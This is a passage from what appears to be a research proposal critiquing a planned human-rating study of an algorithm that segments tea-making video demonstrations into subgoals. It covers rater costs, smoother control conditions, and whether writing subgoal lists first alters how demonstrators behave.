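Paying the raters would cost only about $440, before the platform's fees and the cost of the naming and matching tests. This assumes 30 seconds per judgement and a wage of $10.50 an hour, which *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports paying online workers. The learned segments, five controls and demonstrators' own segments make seven conditions with 725 judgements each, for a total of about 5,100 judgements and 42 hours of work. If the researchers give all five comparisons with controls equal weight, a stricter significance level would raise the cost to about $650. Recruiting 30 demonstrators and having them mark 60 recordings would probably take more time and money than the rating.

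A more serious objection is that raters may reject random segments only because they look odd, as when a clip starts with a hand in mid-air and stops before it reaches anything. The learned segments could then do better simply because the algorithm cuts at pauses. Researchers can test this by adding a control that cuts at randomly chosen moments when the hand is moving slowly, so that its clips start and end about as smoothly as the learned ones. If the learned segments do no better than this control, the algorithm's advantage was probably in finding pauses. Researchers could also show an extra second before and after every segment, with the segment clearly marked, so that no clip seems to start or stop abruptly.

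Writing a list of subgoals may also change how people behave. Someone who writes "fill the kettle, boil the water, warm the pot" may then do these things in that order and pause between them, which would make the subgoals unusually easy for an algorithm to find. The researchers can measure this by randomly assigning half the demonstrators to write their lists after the recording. If the people who wrote lists first take longer, pause more or switch less often between the tea and the toast, the algorithm's score on their recordings won't apply to ordinary tea-making.

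Finally, people may write down the standard recipe instead of their own plan, and such a list would fail Nisbett and Wilson's test because a stranger could have written it. The researchers could make the plans differ by giving each demonstrator an extra instruction, such as to warm the pot first or to make enough for a second cup. They would withhold this instruction from the strangers, the raters and the algorithm.
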